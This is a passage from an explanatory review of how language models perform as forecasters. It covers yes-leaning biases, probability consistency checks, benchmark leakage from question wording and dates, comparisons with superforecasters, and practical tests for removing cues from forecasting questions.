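The training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant appears to set the direction of the lean. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 models before and after this training. It raised the total by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama pairs, though these figures are less certain because two of the versions without this training gave a usable answer only about 60% of the time. It lowered the total by 6 to 16 points in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family, taking Qwen3-14B from 116% to almost exactly 100%. If later training can remove a lean towards the named outcome, that lean can't be an unavoidable result of learning from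 human text.

Sycophancy doesn't obviously explain the lean either. Changing the subject of a scenario from "a person" to "you" or "your friend" moved the totals by less than two points in the two models tested. But nobody in those scenarios stated an opinion, so the models had little to agree with.

Models also differed in which answer they favoured when forecasting scientific results. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether particular research results would appear by a given date. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 favoured Yes, as they had favoured the named outcome in the everyday scenarios. DeepSeek R1 was roughly balanced, and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS favoured No.

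GPT-4o therefore leaned in opposite directions on Metaculus questions and questions about research. The two studies measured the lean differently, but the reversal suggests that it depends on both the model and the type of question. All six models were right between 45% and 53% of the time, whereas always answering No would have been right 57% of the time.

Treating specific claims as less likely than vague ones is reasonable under the conjunction rule, but it can lead a model to the wrong answer. In one pair of questions, GPT-5.4 answered No to a long, specific claim about a new type of painkiller, on the grounds that such an exact finding was unlikely, and Yes to a shorter, vaguer claim. The specific claim came from a published paper, and the vaguer one was a false variant of it.

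### Probabilities that should total 100%

Cho and Koshiyama use a negation check, the simplest kind of consistency check. Consistency checks test whether a model's answers to related questions can all be right. Researchers can run them the same day, without waiting for the outcomes.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure a violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the model. If a model gives an event 60% and its opposite 50%, and will buy $1 tickets at those prices, the bettor sells it both for $1.10 and later pays out exactly $1. Their formula uses a market whose prices move as people trade. With *p* the answer for the event and *q* the answer for its opposite:

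violation = −2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

This measure is zero when *p* + *q* = 1. Answers of 50% and 60% give 0.010, which Paleka and Sudhir's team use as the threshold for failing. Answers of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but they give 0.057 because the same gap counts for more near 0% or 100%.

Search and newer models have not removed the problem. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.1 with web access on ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. The probabilities it gave for a question and its negation should have added up to 100%, but the totals were off by about 22 percentage points (measured by root mean square, an average that gives extra weight to large errors). The error was 28 points for questions from prediction markets and 13 for questions built from data series such as share prices.

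When Yuan and colleagues split an outcome into three or more options and asked about each separately, the sum of the answers missed 100% by about 47 percentage points. Partition dependence predicts this kind of error, because a separate Yes/No question pulls each answer towards 50%. With three options and a weight of 0.3 on 50%, the answers would total 115%. But the paper reports only the size of the errors, so we can't tell whether the totals were too high.

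Some of this inconsistency is random noise, because a model can give different answers to an identical question. Averaging ten runs reduced the squared violations by 42%. If they were pure noise, it would have reduced them by 90%, which implies that noise accounts for a little under half. The rest persists from run to run, and its most likely cause is the wording of the question, perhaps partly because the wording affects what the model searches for.

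Models give much more consistent probabilities when they can see their earlier answers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three models on 30 sets of related ForecastBench questions. When each question had its own chat, a bettor could have exploited inconsistent answers in more than half of the sets for almost every model and rule. When related questions were asked in one chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to a single set for Gemma 4. The models can evidently make their probabilities add up, but not with answers they can't see.

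The measured violation also depends on whether researchers ask a model to write a probability or use the probability it assigns to "yes" as its next word. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the two methods on 480 pairs of opposite questions about how to label an item. Qwen3.8-27B's next-word probabilities added up to a total more than ten points away from 100% in 67% of pairs, compared with 12% for its written probabilities. But the written probabilities were crude, since 70% of them were either 0.95 or 0.05, and in 57 pairs the model put both a statement and its opposite on the same side of 50%.

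Consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate. Among the 2024 models that Paleka and colleagues tested for consistency, the correlation between average violation and Brier score was as high as 0.85. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites evidence that rewarding a model for accurate forecasts also reduces its violations, even without a reward for consistency.

Making a model's forecasts consistent does not necessarily make them accurate. A model that assigns 50% to every question passes the negation check perfectly, because its probabilities for an event and its negation always add up to 100%, but its forecasts are uninformative. When Yuan and colleagues had a language model with no special training reconcile GPT-5.1's conflicting forecasts, it removed every violation but made the Brier score 4% worse. A model trained to reconcile forecasts, which also read the reasons behind each one, removed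 89% of the negation error and improved the Brier score by 9%. Without those reasons, accuracy improved by less than 3%.

### Showing a model someone else's forecast

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more accurate on ForecastBench when it saw the crowd's forecast, and later models also use such numbers. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models stay close to a market's price when the prompt includes it but avoid the extremes, tending to give a lower probability when the price implies that an outcome is almost certain.

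The way a prompt presents a market's price also affects the model's forecasts. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) covers markets on which words executives will use in earnings calls. Forecasts were better calibrated when the prompt told the model to treat the market's probability as a baseline to evaluate. The improvement was largest where the market price indicated high uncertainty.

Neither experiment shows that a model's forecast depends on who supplied the number. To test this, researchers would have to give the model the same 70%, labeled in turn as a market price, an expert's estimate and the user's own guess. No one appears to have published such a test on forecasting questions. By the odds rule, the number should move the forecast most when it is attributed to the best-informed source. A forecast that moved equally under every label would suggest anchoring, and one that moved most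 for the user's guess would suggest sycophancy.

### The same manipulations on people and models

People tend to agree with whatever statement a questionnaire puts to them, a bias survey researchers call acquiescence. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises two studies that looked for human survey biases in language models. In 2024 Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions and found that the models' biases generally did not resemble people's. In 2025 Braun tried 37,975 variations on legal texts and found that models leaned towards answering No in English, the opposite of acquiescence.

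The models in Framing QA mostly did better when the right answer was Yes, which seems closer to how humans respond. The conflict is less puzzling because Framing QA also found that some models strongly favour Yes and others strongly favour No. A researcher can't assume that different models will lean the same way.

Models seem less prone than people to the conjunction error. In Tversky and Kahneman's health survey problem, 65% of people made it. Cho and Koshiyama tested five recent models on 50 items and found error rates of 0% to 10%. The comparison is rough because the people and the models answered different items, and the models' training data certainly included discussion of the Linda problem.

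The same five models broke a less famous rule in 27% to 47% of cases. The rule is that an outcome's probability should never fall as the evidence for it grows stronger. Avoiding a well-known fallacy is therefore weak evidence that a model handles probabilities sensibly in general.

### Errors that models share

If different models react to a question in the same way, averaging their forecasts won't remove the effect. Spiro found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means they always rose and fell together. The correlation stayed about the same when Spiro left out the 27% of questions whose answers the models may have remembered. Spiro concludes that the three behave like "a single oracle with noise" and suggests overlapping training text and similar later training as causes.

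The correlation overstates how much the models share mistakes, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and every model faces the same outcome. Suppose 40% of questions resolve Yes, and two forecasters answer at random, independently of each other and of the outcomes, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The outcomes have a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and each forecaster's answers add 0.04. The correlation between their errors is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.04), or about 0.86, even though their forecasts are unrelated.

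Spiro compares 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research. A fairer test would compute the figure for people on the same 568 questions, or compare the models' forecasts separately for questions that resolved Yes and those that resolved No.

The shared lean towards Yes is better evidence of a common fault, because random answers would not produce it in all three models. It has also changed the most. GPT-5.4's answers to opposite questions add up to 110% and Claude Opus 4.6's to 95%, so an average of the two would add up to about 102.5%, closer to 100% than either. Averaging the three 2024 models would not have removed the lean, because they all leaned towards Yes.

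Models may have learned some of these errors from people. Before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the Metaculus crowd's errors across five topics resembled the models' errors, with a correlation of 0.87, though five points are too few to be sure. Spiro also tested whether models had influenced the crowd, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch. The crowd moved towards the models' later forecasts, but only about as much as it would have by moving towards the truth. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

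## Benchmarks that test language models as forecasters

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. The most direct way to build one for forecasting is to collect forecasts on open questions and wait for the outcomes, but some questions take years to resolve, and by then the models are obsolete. Many researchers backtest instead, because they can score a model on past events the same day.

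A backtest measures forecasting only if the model doesn't already know the outcomes. Some of Spiro's Metaculus questions had closed as early as 2019, well before the models' training ended. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as probably remembered because all three models answered them correctly with more than 95% confidence. Without those questions, the models' Brier scores (lower is better) rose from 0.16–0.18 to 0.21–0.25. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. Some of the rise would occur even if the models had remembered nothing, because the filter removes only questions they answered correctly.

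Testers can rule out memory by using only events that happened after the model's release, but a question can still give away its outcome.

### Questions with only one possible answer

Paleka and colleagues call it logical leakage when the answer to a question follows from the fact that someone can already score it, as with the question about Queen Elizabeth's hundredth birthday. The wording determines which answer leaks. If the question has resolved and 2040 is still in the future, the answer must be Yes to "Will the treaty collapse before 2040?" and No to "Will the treaty survive until 2040?"

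Paleka and colleagues looked for such questions in published benchmarks. In a dataset by Danny Halawi and colleagues, whose questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, at least 3.8% of the questions had this problem, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" The share was at least 10% in a dataset by Zhengwei Tao and colleagues, whose questions had all resolved by August 2024.

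These shares are large enough to matter because forecasters' scores are close together. Suppose a model would have answered 50% to each of these questions but deduces the answer instead. Its Brier score on them falls from 0.25 to zero, which lowers its overall score by 0.0095 if they make up 3.8% of the set and by 0.025 if they make up 10%. The gap between superforecasters and the best model on ForecastBench in 2024 was 0.026. The benefit would be larger if the model would otherwise have thought a civil war unlikely, and zero if it never deduced the answer.

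Testers can prevent logical leakage by keeping a question only if they could have confirmed either answer by the day of the test. This rule excludes the Sudan question regardless of what happened in Sudan, and it leaves fewer questions, with nearer deadlines. The supply was already shrinking because developers now release models sooner after their training cutoffs and replace them faster, which leaves less time for events to happen between a model's cutoff and its replacement.

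### Questions written after the event

To get more questions, some researchers have a language model write them from news reports, as if someone had asked them before the event. These back-generated questions tend to be about things that happened, because that is mostly what the news covers. For example, a reporter will cover schools closing in Nevada but not schools staying open in Washington.

The question about a body in a Detroit trash can comes from a dataset of this kind by Hui Dai and colleagues. Another is whether a recall of apple juice containing arsenic would grow to 133,500 cases by September 2024. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, though they call that judgment subjective.

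Good forecasting habits lead to mistakes on such questions. A strange detail is normally a reason to lower the forecast, but here it is a sign that the writer copied it from a report, so it makes Yes more likely. GPT-5.4 made this kind of mistake about the painkiller claim.

A question's deadline can also hint at its answer. People who ask in advance often choose a round date, such as the end of a year, while a question built from an article tends to take its date from the article. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* gives the example of a question, built from a news report of 17 July 2025, about who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by that date. A date that isn't round is weak evidence that a question came from an article if the event was publicly scheduled, as this vote was, but stronger evidence if nothing was scheduled.

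The questions missing from a dataset can also give away answers to the ones it includes. Suppose a company shuts down in early 2025. In 2024, people could sensibly have asked what its revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025, and the answer would have been zero. After the shutdown, reporters write little about the company, so a question generator that works from news articles is unlikely to ask. A model given a revenue question from such a dataset can therefore infer that the company probably survived.

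Some researchers balance the numbers of Yes and No answers by adding altered copies of their questions that resolve the opposite way. The original questions are still oddly specific, though, and a model may learn to tell reported details from invented ones.

### Predicting answers from the question alone

To measure these cues, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small 2021 model, to predict answers from the question text alone. They trained it on earlier questions and tested it on later ones. For Yes/No questions, they also made the two answers equally common, so the model couldn't score well by always giving the same one.

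| Questions | Classifier's accuracy | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from news, four options | up to 80% | 25% |
| Rebuilt with a newer model and better prompts, four options | 55% | 25% |
| Manifold, Yes/No | 59% | 50% |
| Metaculus, Yes/No | 55% | 50% |

The main text of the 2025 version gives the 80% figure as "over 80%" for Yes/No questions from the news dataset, but the appendix, which describes the experiment, gives it as "up to 80%" for four-option questions. Both may be true, since the appendix describes accuracy as high "even" with four options. However, the appendix reports no separate Yes/No result for the news dataset, so the four-option result is better documented.

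The news-generated questions gave away much more about their answers than the ones people wrote in advance. A classifier that is right on 59% of Yes/No questions, and always gives its answer a 59% probability, has a Brier score of 0.59 × 0.41, or 0.242. At 55% accuracy the score is 0.248. Both are barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. At 80% accuracy the score would be 0.16.

The classifier's small advantage on Manifold and Metaculus may not come entirely from flaws in the questions. For example, Manifold users' questions about unwanted events in their own lives resolve Yes only 27% of the time. A classifier could learn this pattern from the text, and the pattern would be just as useful for new questions.

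The results also measure how much the questions reveal about their answers, not how much of that information any tested model uses. DeBERTa saw thousands of answers from the same dataset during training, whereas a chatbot taking the test may have no indication that its questions came from the news. Paleka and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, say they have no proof that fixing these problems would lower published scores. They argue that the scores are hard to trust because models could have used the shortcuts. If every model benefited equally, the rankings would still be right even though the scores were too good.

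### Dates in prompts and searches

A model can make the deduction about the Queen only if it has information about when the test is taking place, which the prompt often contains. A reported copy of the standing instructions for Anthropic's Claude app in 2025 includes the fact that Donald Trump had been inaugurated that January, although the model's training data ended in November 2024. Those instructions would have made any backtest set before the election useless.

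Testers sometimes tell a model that it is living in the past and should ignore later events. This instruction changes what the model reports without removing what it has learned. GPT-4o described a November 2023 meeting only after testers moved the cutoff stated in the prompt by a month, which suggests that a model can appear to lack information it has learned.

A "fake date" test checks whether a model has hidden knowledge of this kind. Suppose an economist gives a model ten years of inflation figures and asks for the next one, first with the true dates and then with every date shifted by several years. The figures are identical, so any change in the forecast comes from the dates. If the model is accurate only with the true dates, it is probably recalling the answer. A changed forecast alone is weaker evidence of recall, because inflation behaved differently in the 1970s than in the 2010s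 and a sensible forecaster would take that into account.

Limiting a search engine to old pages is unreliable too. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned that year's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Even correctly dated pages can give away the future, because today's search engine selects which ones appear. A search for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 returned results about American politics, a connection that became strong only after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. A model backtested on questions about 2020 could use these results to predict that something important would happen there.

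### Copying human forecasts

Many benchmarks take their questions from forecasting sites, where people have often discussed them for months. Manifold users, for example, began betting in May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model's training data may include such forecasts, or the model may find them when it searches. A model that matches the accuracy of human forecasters may therefore only be repeating their forecasts.

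Hiding the crowd's forecasts from a model is difficult because they spread across the web. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every model the crowd's forecast and measuring how much the model improves on it. Human forecasters face the same test, since they can see the crowd's forecast and have to beat it to stand out.

### Live questions and fixed templates

ForecastBench avoids most of the problems of backtesting by asking only about the future. It publishes new questions every two weeks, and AI teams have 24 hours to submit forecasts. Nobody knows the outcomes at that point, so the questions can't reveal them. The drawback is the wait for outcomes, which can be up to ten years.

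Half of the questions come from forecasting sites, and software produces the other half by filling in fixed templates with data series. Karger and colleagues ask for eight forecasts on each template question, for dates from a week to ten years ahead. Examples from the templates include:

- whether a country will have more protests in the next 30 days than its recent monthly average, or more than ten times as many;
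- whether a French weather station will be warmer on one date than on another;
- whether a swimmer will still hold a world record;
- whether a company's share price will be higher.

Templates remove the cues that come from a writer's choice of words. A question about protests in Niger has the same form as one about protests in Norway, so the wording doesn't hint at what the asker expects in either country. Asking about every date also removes the hint that an unusual deadline can give.

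But each template has its own base rate, and some are probably near 0% or 100%. Protests rarely increase tenfold in a month, and most swimming records last at least a week. A model can do well by learning how often each template resolves Yes and looking up the latest figures. That is a real forecasting skill, but it may be weak evidence of how well the model would forecast a coup or a new treaty.

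Paleka and colleagues also object that conflict questions dominate ForecastBench. These make up about half of its question pool, 3,220 of roughly 6,400, but that share overstates the problem. Karger and colleagues sample evenly across sources rather than in proportion to the pool, so conflict questions make up a much smaller share of each test.

### Replaying old markets

In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) backtest models on Polymarket questions that have already resolved, and try to keep the answers from leaking by controlling what the models can read. The cutoff for each question is the day before its market closed or 31 January 2026, whichever came first. The models can search only a fixed archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments, and the database checks each item's date so that it returns only those written before the cutoff. All nine models came out before the period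 the questions cover, so the answers couldn't have been in their training data.

Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models. The best result was for Qwen3-32B, which went from 0.234 to 0.179. But on questions about entertainment, searching introduced more errors than it corrected. Most of these were about whether a song would reach number one, and nearly all resolved No. Models stayed close to that base rate without the archive, but with it they found fans' excited posts and treated them as evidence for Yes.

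Hindcast keeps later text out of the searches, but Ye and colleagues used the outcomes to choose its questions. To find questions that Reddit users had discussed, they had a language model judge how strongly earlier Reddit posts supported the actual outcome, and kept only questions with strong support. This rule also tends to drop questions on which Reddit users were confident and wrong, so a model that relies on Reddit will look better on this test than it would on new questions.

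They then balanced the answers. Of the 3,427 questions in the original pool with a Yes or No outcome, 83% were No. The final 216 include 106 Yes and 110 No. This prevents a model from scoring well by always answering No, but it also penalises good calibration. Suppose an event like those in the pool really has a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. The selection raised the odds of Yes by a factor of:

(106/110) / (576/2,851) ≈ 4.8

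Among the selected questions, events with a 20% chance therefore resolve Yes about 54% of the time. A correct forecast of 20% will look far too low, and so will the market price that Hindcast uses for comparison. A model can score much better by multiplying its odds of Yes by 4.8 to account for the balancing, without any more information about the events.

### Open-ended answers and training on old questions

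An open-ended question has no listed options that could give away its answer. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Nikhil Chandak and colleagues have models write their own answer, such as a name or a place, and state the probability *q* that it is right. A correct answer scores 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one −*q*², with higher scores being better. If the model's true chance of being right is *c*, its expected score is 2*cq* − *q*². This is highest when *q* = *c*, where it equals *c*². The model therefore scores best on average by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is.

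Lucky guesses are rare on open-ended questions, whereas a guess at a Yes/No question is right half the time. But the wording of an open-ended question can reveal that an event will happen. One of the team's examples asks which company the US government will buy a stake of more than 5% in by September 2025. Like a "when" question, it presupposes that the event will happen, which a forecaster in early 2025 might have doubted.

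Chandak's team generated its questions from news reports and used them both to train a model and to test it. The cues can do more harm in training because the model, like DeBERTa, sees thousands of questions from one source together with their answers. If oddly specific details usually mean the answer is Yes, training will reward the model for learning that pattern.

The team therefore filtered the questions. A language model wrote 744,963 candidate questions from 248,321 articles. A second model rejected 60% of them, mostly because the article didn't clearly support the answer. It then picked the best question from each article and rewrote any text that revealed the answer. The team discarded 6,760 questions in which the answer still appeared word for word. After further filters, 52,183 remained.

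A model trained without the step that removes leaks became worse at forecasting, possibly because it had learned shortcuts. A model trained with only that step improved, but it needed three times as much data and computing to do as well as one trained with all the filters.

These filters remove answers that appear in the text, but not presuppositions or dates that hint at the answer. The team's own test used different newspapers from the training set, so habits peculiar to one newspaper wouldn't help the model. But the team produced both sets in the same way, so habits common to all news-generated questions would still help. The team's tests on FutureX, a benchmark by other researchers, are therefore better evidence that the model learned to forecast.

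Training can also teach a model what happened instead of how to predict. A model that learns who won an election can easily answer a later training question about who won the primary in the winner's party. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but then the model has always been trained on events shortly before the one it predicts, so it gets little practice at predicting far ahead.

### Where models stand against superforecasters

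AI systems only recently reached rough parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). In July 2026, the institute reported likely parity. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models with news searches. A test of whether it was as accurate as superforecasters gave p = 0.41, which is consistent with equal skill. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16.

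Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from forecasting sites. In an early ranking on template questions, 17 systems placed ahead of superforecasters. The institute notes that language models may have an advantage on template questions because looking up a lot of data helps in answering them.

The events were still in the future, so logical leakage, back-generated questions, memory and leaky searches can't explain these results. Copying the market's price could, because ForecastBench shows it to forecasters. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. That looks like copying, although about half of the market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, and any two sensible forecasters would agree closely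 on those.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what copying would earn. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect forecasts earn 100:

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

These were the results for market questions in August 2026, after the benchmark's adjustment for difficulty:

| Forecaster | Index (higher is better) |
|---|---|
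| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days later | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The price accounts for most of the test models' accuracy, and they would have done better by repeating it. Of the 527 forecasters that Dominus analysed, 442 were significantly less accurate than the later price. That standard is demanding because the later price was ten days newer than the one in their prompts, though a system with web access could have looked it up.

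Cassi's system can't have beaten the market's price just by copying it, and the superforecasters had seen that price too. The system might still be combining prices from several sites, which could be more accurate than any one of them. Both Cassi's lead and the superforecasters' lead are uncertain, because each passes an ordinary significance test against the later price but neither does after a correction for the 527 comparisons. Dominus argues that the correction is too strict for these two results, because other people had singled them out beforehand.

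Cues in the wording of market questions probably matter little. They improved DeBERTa's Brier score by less than 0.01 on Manifold and Metaculus. Traders also read the same wording, so the price should already reflect some of the information in these cues.

A bias similar to logical leakage but weaker could still affect the ranking. Market questions count only once they have resolved, and a question about whether something will happen by 2035 can resolve this year only if it happens. Forecasters who lean towards Yes therefore look better until the questions that resolve No are counted. The superforecasters' questions date from July 2024, and 57 of their 90 market questions had resolved by August 2026. The newest AI systems' questions have had much less time to resolve. Nobody appears to have measured how much this helps those systems.

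The comparison with people is also indirect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* acknowledges that its original superforecasters and the latest models answered no questions in common, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for question difficulty. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results appear to be out yet.

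Metaculus's tournament avoids that problem by giving professionals and bots the same live questions. Wilson reports that the bots' average score against the professionals, where zero means equal performance, was −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last two gaps are too small to show which group was better, which supports the institute's finding of rough parity. Even so, four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every individual bot in the summer.

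## How to test a question for cues and rewrite it

People who write forecasting questions can use five checks to find most of the cues described so far before anyone answers. A writer can do the simplest check with a few colleagues in an afternoon, while others need hundreds of respondents or a large set of old questions.

### Ask readers what the writer expects

The easiest check is to show people a question, without its outcome or anyone's forecast, and ask what probability they think its writer would give. The aim is to learn what the wording conveys, so they should not give their own forecast. Leong and colleagues similarly asked students about the typical basketball player instead of the one described.

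Readers will also draw on what they know about the subject. To limit this, the writer can replace names with labels and have a second group read a plainer version. In an invented example, the first group reads "Will Country A's embattled government fall this year?" and guesses that the writer thinks the probability is 70%. The second group reads "Will Country A's government leave office this year?" and guesses 45%. The labels leave readers little else to go on, so most of the 25-point gap must come from "embattled" and "fall".

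Such a gap shows that the wording conveys an expectation, but forecasters may not act on that expectation. The check can also miss cues that affect people without their noticing. In the experiment by Holmes and colleagues on girls, boys and maths, the comparison had the most effect on participants who didn't name it as an influence.

### Give random groups different versions

A researcher can measure how far a cue moves forecasts by giving random halves of a sample different versions of a question and comparing the average answers. Survey researchers call this a split-ballot experiment. The two versions should differ in only one feature, such as a word, the unit or the answer options. By contrast, the public survey on extinction changed three things at once.

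The main cost is the number of respondents. A common rule of thumb is:

people per group ≈ 16 × (*s* / *d*)²

Here *s* is the standard deviation of people's answers and *d* is the smallest difference the researcher wants to detect. Groups of this size give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of *d* at the usual 5% significance level. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, detecting a 5-point difference takes 400 people per group. Splitting the same 800 people among four versions leaves 200 for each and raises the smallest difference the researcher can reliably detect between two versions to about 7 points.

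Researchers need fewer respondents if they vary several features of a question independently, as DellaVigna and colleagues did with four features. If half of the 800 people see each wording, and half of each of those groups see each unit, all 800 answers count towards both comparisons. Testing whether the wording matters more with one unit than with the other would still take a larger sample.

A language model can answer every version of the question, but its answers also vary by chance. A tester should therefore ask each version several times and check whether the answers differ more between versions than between repeats of the same version.

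A split-ballot experiment can't reveal a cue that all the versions share, such as a one-sided background paragraph. It also doesn't show which version gets better forecasts, because that depends on the outcome.

### Ask the question and its opposite

Suppose one group puts the chance that a bill will pass at 62% on average, and another group puts the chance that it will fail to pass at 50%. The total is 112%, which is 12 points over 100%. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points, the total has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the excess is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 20 people in each group, the standard error would be about 8 points, and the excess could easily be due to chance.

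To combine the two answers, the researcher converts the second into a chance of passing (100% − 50% = 50%) and averages it with 62% to get 56%.

That is the right correction only if both wordings inflate the outcome they name by the same amount. Let *b* be what people would believe without the cue, *x* the amount that "pass" adds to the first answer, and *y* the amount that "fail to pass" adds to the second:

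- first answer = *b* + *x*
- second answer = (100% − *b*) + *y*
- total = 100% + *x* + *y*
- average after conversion = *b* + (*x* − *y*)/2

The total shows that *x* and *y* add up to 12 points, but not how large each one is. If each is 6, the belief is 56%. If "pass" caused all 12 points, the belief is 50%, and if "fail to pass" caused them, the belief is 62%.

Some cues leave the total unchanged. If both groups read a background paragraph that makes passage seem 10 points more likely, the first answer rises by 10 and the second falls by 10. The total is still 112%, and the average is 10 points too high.

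Even a perfect estimate of what people believe can be wrong about the bill. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts a language model's answers to related questions to make them consistent with each other. The answers became more consistent on the rules they had optimised for, but not on other rules, and were no more accurate.

The two questions also have to be true opposites. "Will the Senate reject the bill?" is not the opposite of "Will the Senate pass the bill?", because the Senate may never vote. Paleka and colleagues used a language model to discard pairs whose resolution criteria failed this test.

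Adding "not" to a question makes a true opposite, but the online guide *how to write forecasting questions* advises against negations because readers easily overlook the word. Suppose everyone gives a treaty a 10% chance of collapsing, but one in twenty readers of "Will the treaty not collapse?" misses the "not". The average answer to that question is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 10% = 86%. Adding the 10% average for "Will the treaty collapse?" gives 96% instead of 100%. The missing 4 points look like the effect of a cue but come from misreading.

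The opposite of a question can sound absurd. "Will the Netherlands refrain from invading Belgium before 2030?" makes readers wonder whether the writer has heard about a possible invasion. Paleka and colleagues had a similar problem when software combined unrelated questions. An example would be whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion by 2030 if Sri Lanka's rice production grows 40% by 2040. They had a model rate how relevant the parts of 2,000 combinations were to each other, and kept the 200 highest-rated for each consistency rule.

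### Train a classifier on the question text

A researcher with a large set of resolved questions can test whether their text predicts their answers by training a classifier, as Paleka's team did with DeBERTa. Like them, the researcher should balance the Yes and No answers and test the classifier on later questions than the ones it trained on. Without that time split, the classifier could learn an event's outcome from another question about the same event. It should see only the question text, with no news or search results. The researcher can then compare its accuracy with that of guessing.

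Suppose the classifier gets 118 of 200 balanced test questions right, or 59%. Guessing would get 100 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. The classifier is therefore 18/7.1, or about 2.5, standard deviations above chance, and guessing would do that well less than 1% of the time. An accuracy of 55% on the same questions would be only 1.4 standard deviations above chance, and at that accuracy it would take 625 questions to reach 2.5.

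This calculation assumes that the questions are independent. If each event had four questions, and the classifier always got all four right or all four wrong, there would be only 50 independent tests, and 59% would be 1.3 standard errors above chance.

Researchers developed the method for tests of language understanding. In one widely used dataset, a model must decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Paid online workers wrote the second sentences. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the second sentence alone, and it did much better than always giving the most common answer. They suggest that the framing of the writing task led workers to use patterns of wording that hinted at the answer.

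A dataset can contain cues even when a classifier does no better than guessing. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) made a version of the same dataset with a code word in each sentence. The two words together gave away the answer, but neither did alone, so a classifier that saw only one sentence could do no better than chance. They also found a subtler case in the original data. A classifier that saw only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time, and adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%. When that noun was "camera", for example, the classifier learned that a sentence about a crying child was probably a contradiction, because children near cameras in that dataset tend to be smiling.

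A classifier trained only on the titles of forecasting questions could likewise miss a cue that depends on the title and the deadline together, so its training data should include every field that forecasters see. Feng and colleagues also point out that people who inspect items one at a time can't see patterns that exist only across the whole dataset, so the classifier is worth running even after readers have approved every question.

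### Check that every answer could have been scored

To apply Paleka and colleagues' rule against logical leakage, the tester can write down the earliest date on which someone could confirm each possible answer. For "Will the treaty collapse before 2040?", Yes could be confirmed on the day of the collapse, but No only on 1 January 2040. The question is safe to use only after the later date. For "Will the economy shrink in the last quarter of 2026?", either answer would be confirmed when the statistics office publishes its figure, so neither can leak early.

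This removes all logical leakage if the dates are right, but it doesn't help with details copied from the news. By mid-November 2024, a tester could have confirmed either answer to the question about a body in a Detroit trash can.

Testers need a separate check for answers stated in the question's text. The filter in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* examines the title, background and resolution criteria one by one, because an answer removed from one part may remain in another.

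### Rewriting a leading question

Suppose an invented campaign group called Rein In Big AI asks, "When will Congress finally rein in dangerous AI?" The possible answers are 2027, 2028, 2029 and "2030 or later". The background says that public anger is growing and quotes a senator who calls a law "only a matter of time". The writer can remove the cues in five stages:

| Cue | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
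| Presupposition | "When will Congress finally rein in dangerous AI?" | "When, if ever, will Congress rein in AI?", with "never" as a fifth option |
| Threshold | "Rein in AI" | Require developers to get federal approval before releasing at least some AI models |
| Option set | 2027, 2028, 2029, 2030 or later, never | Yes or No, for a law enacted before January 1, 2030 |
| Source | Rein In Big AI | No name until after the forecast |
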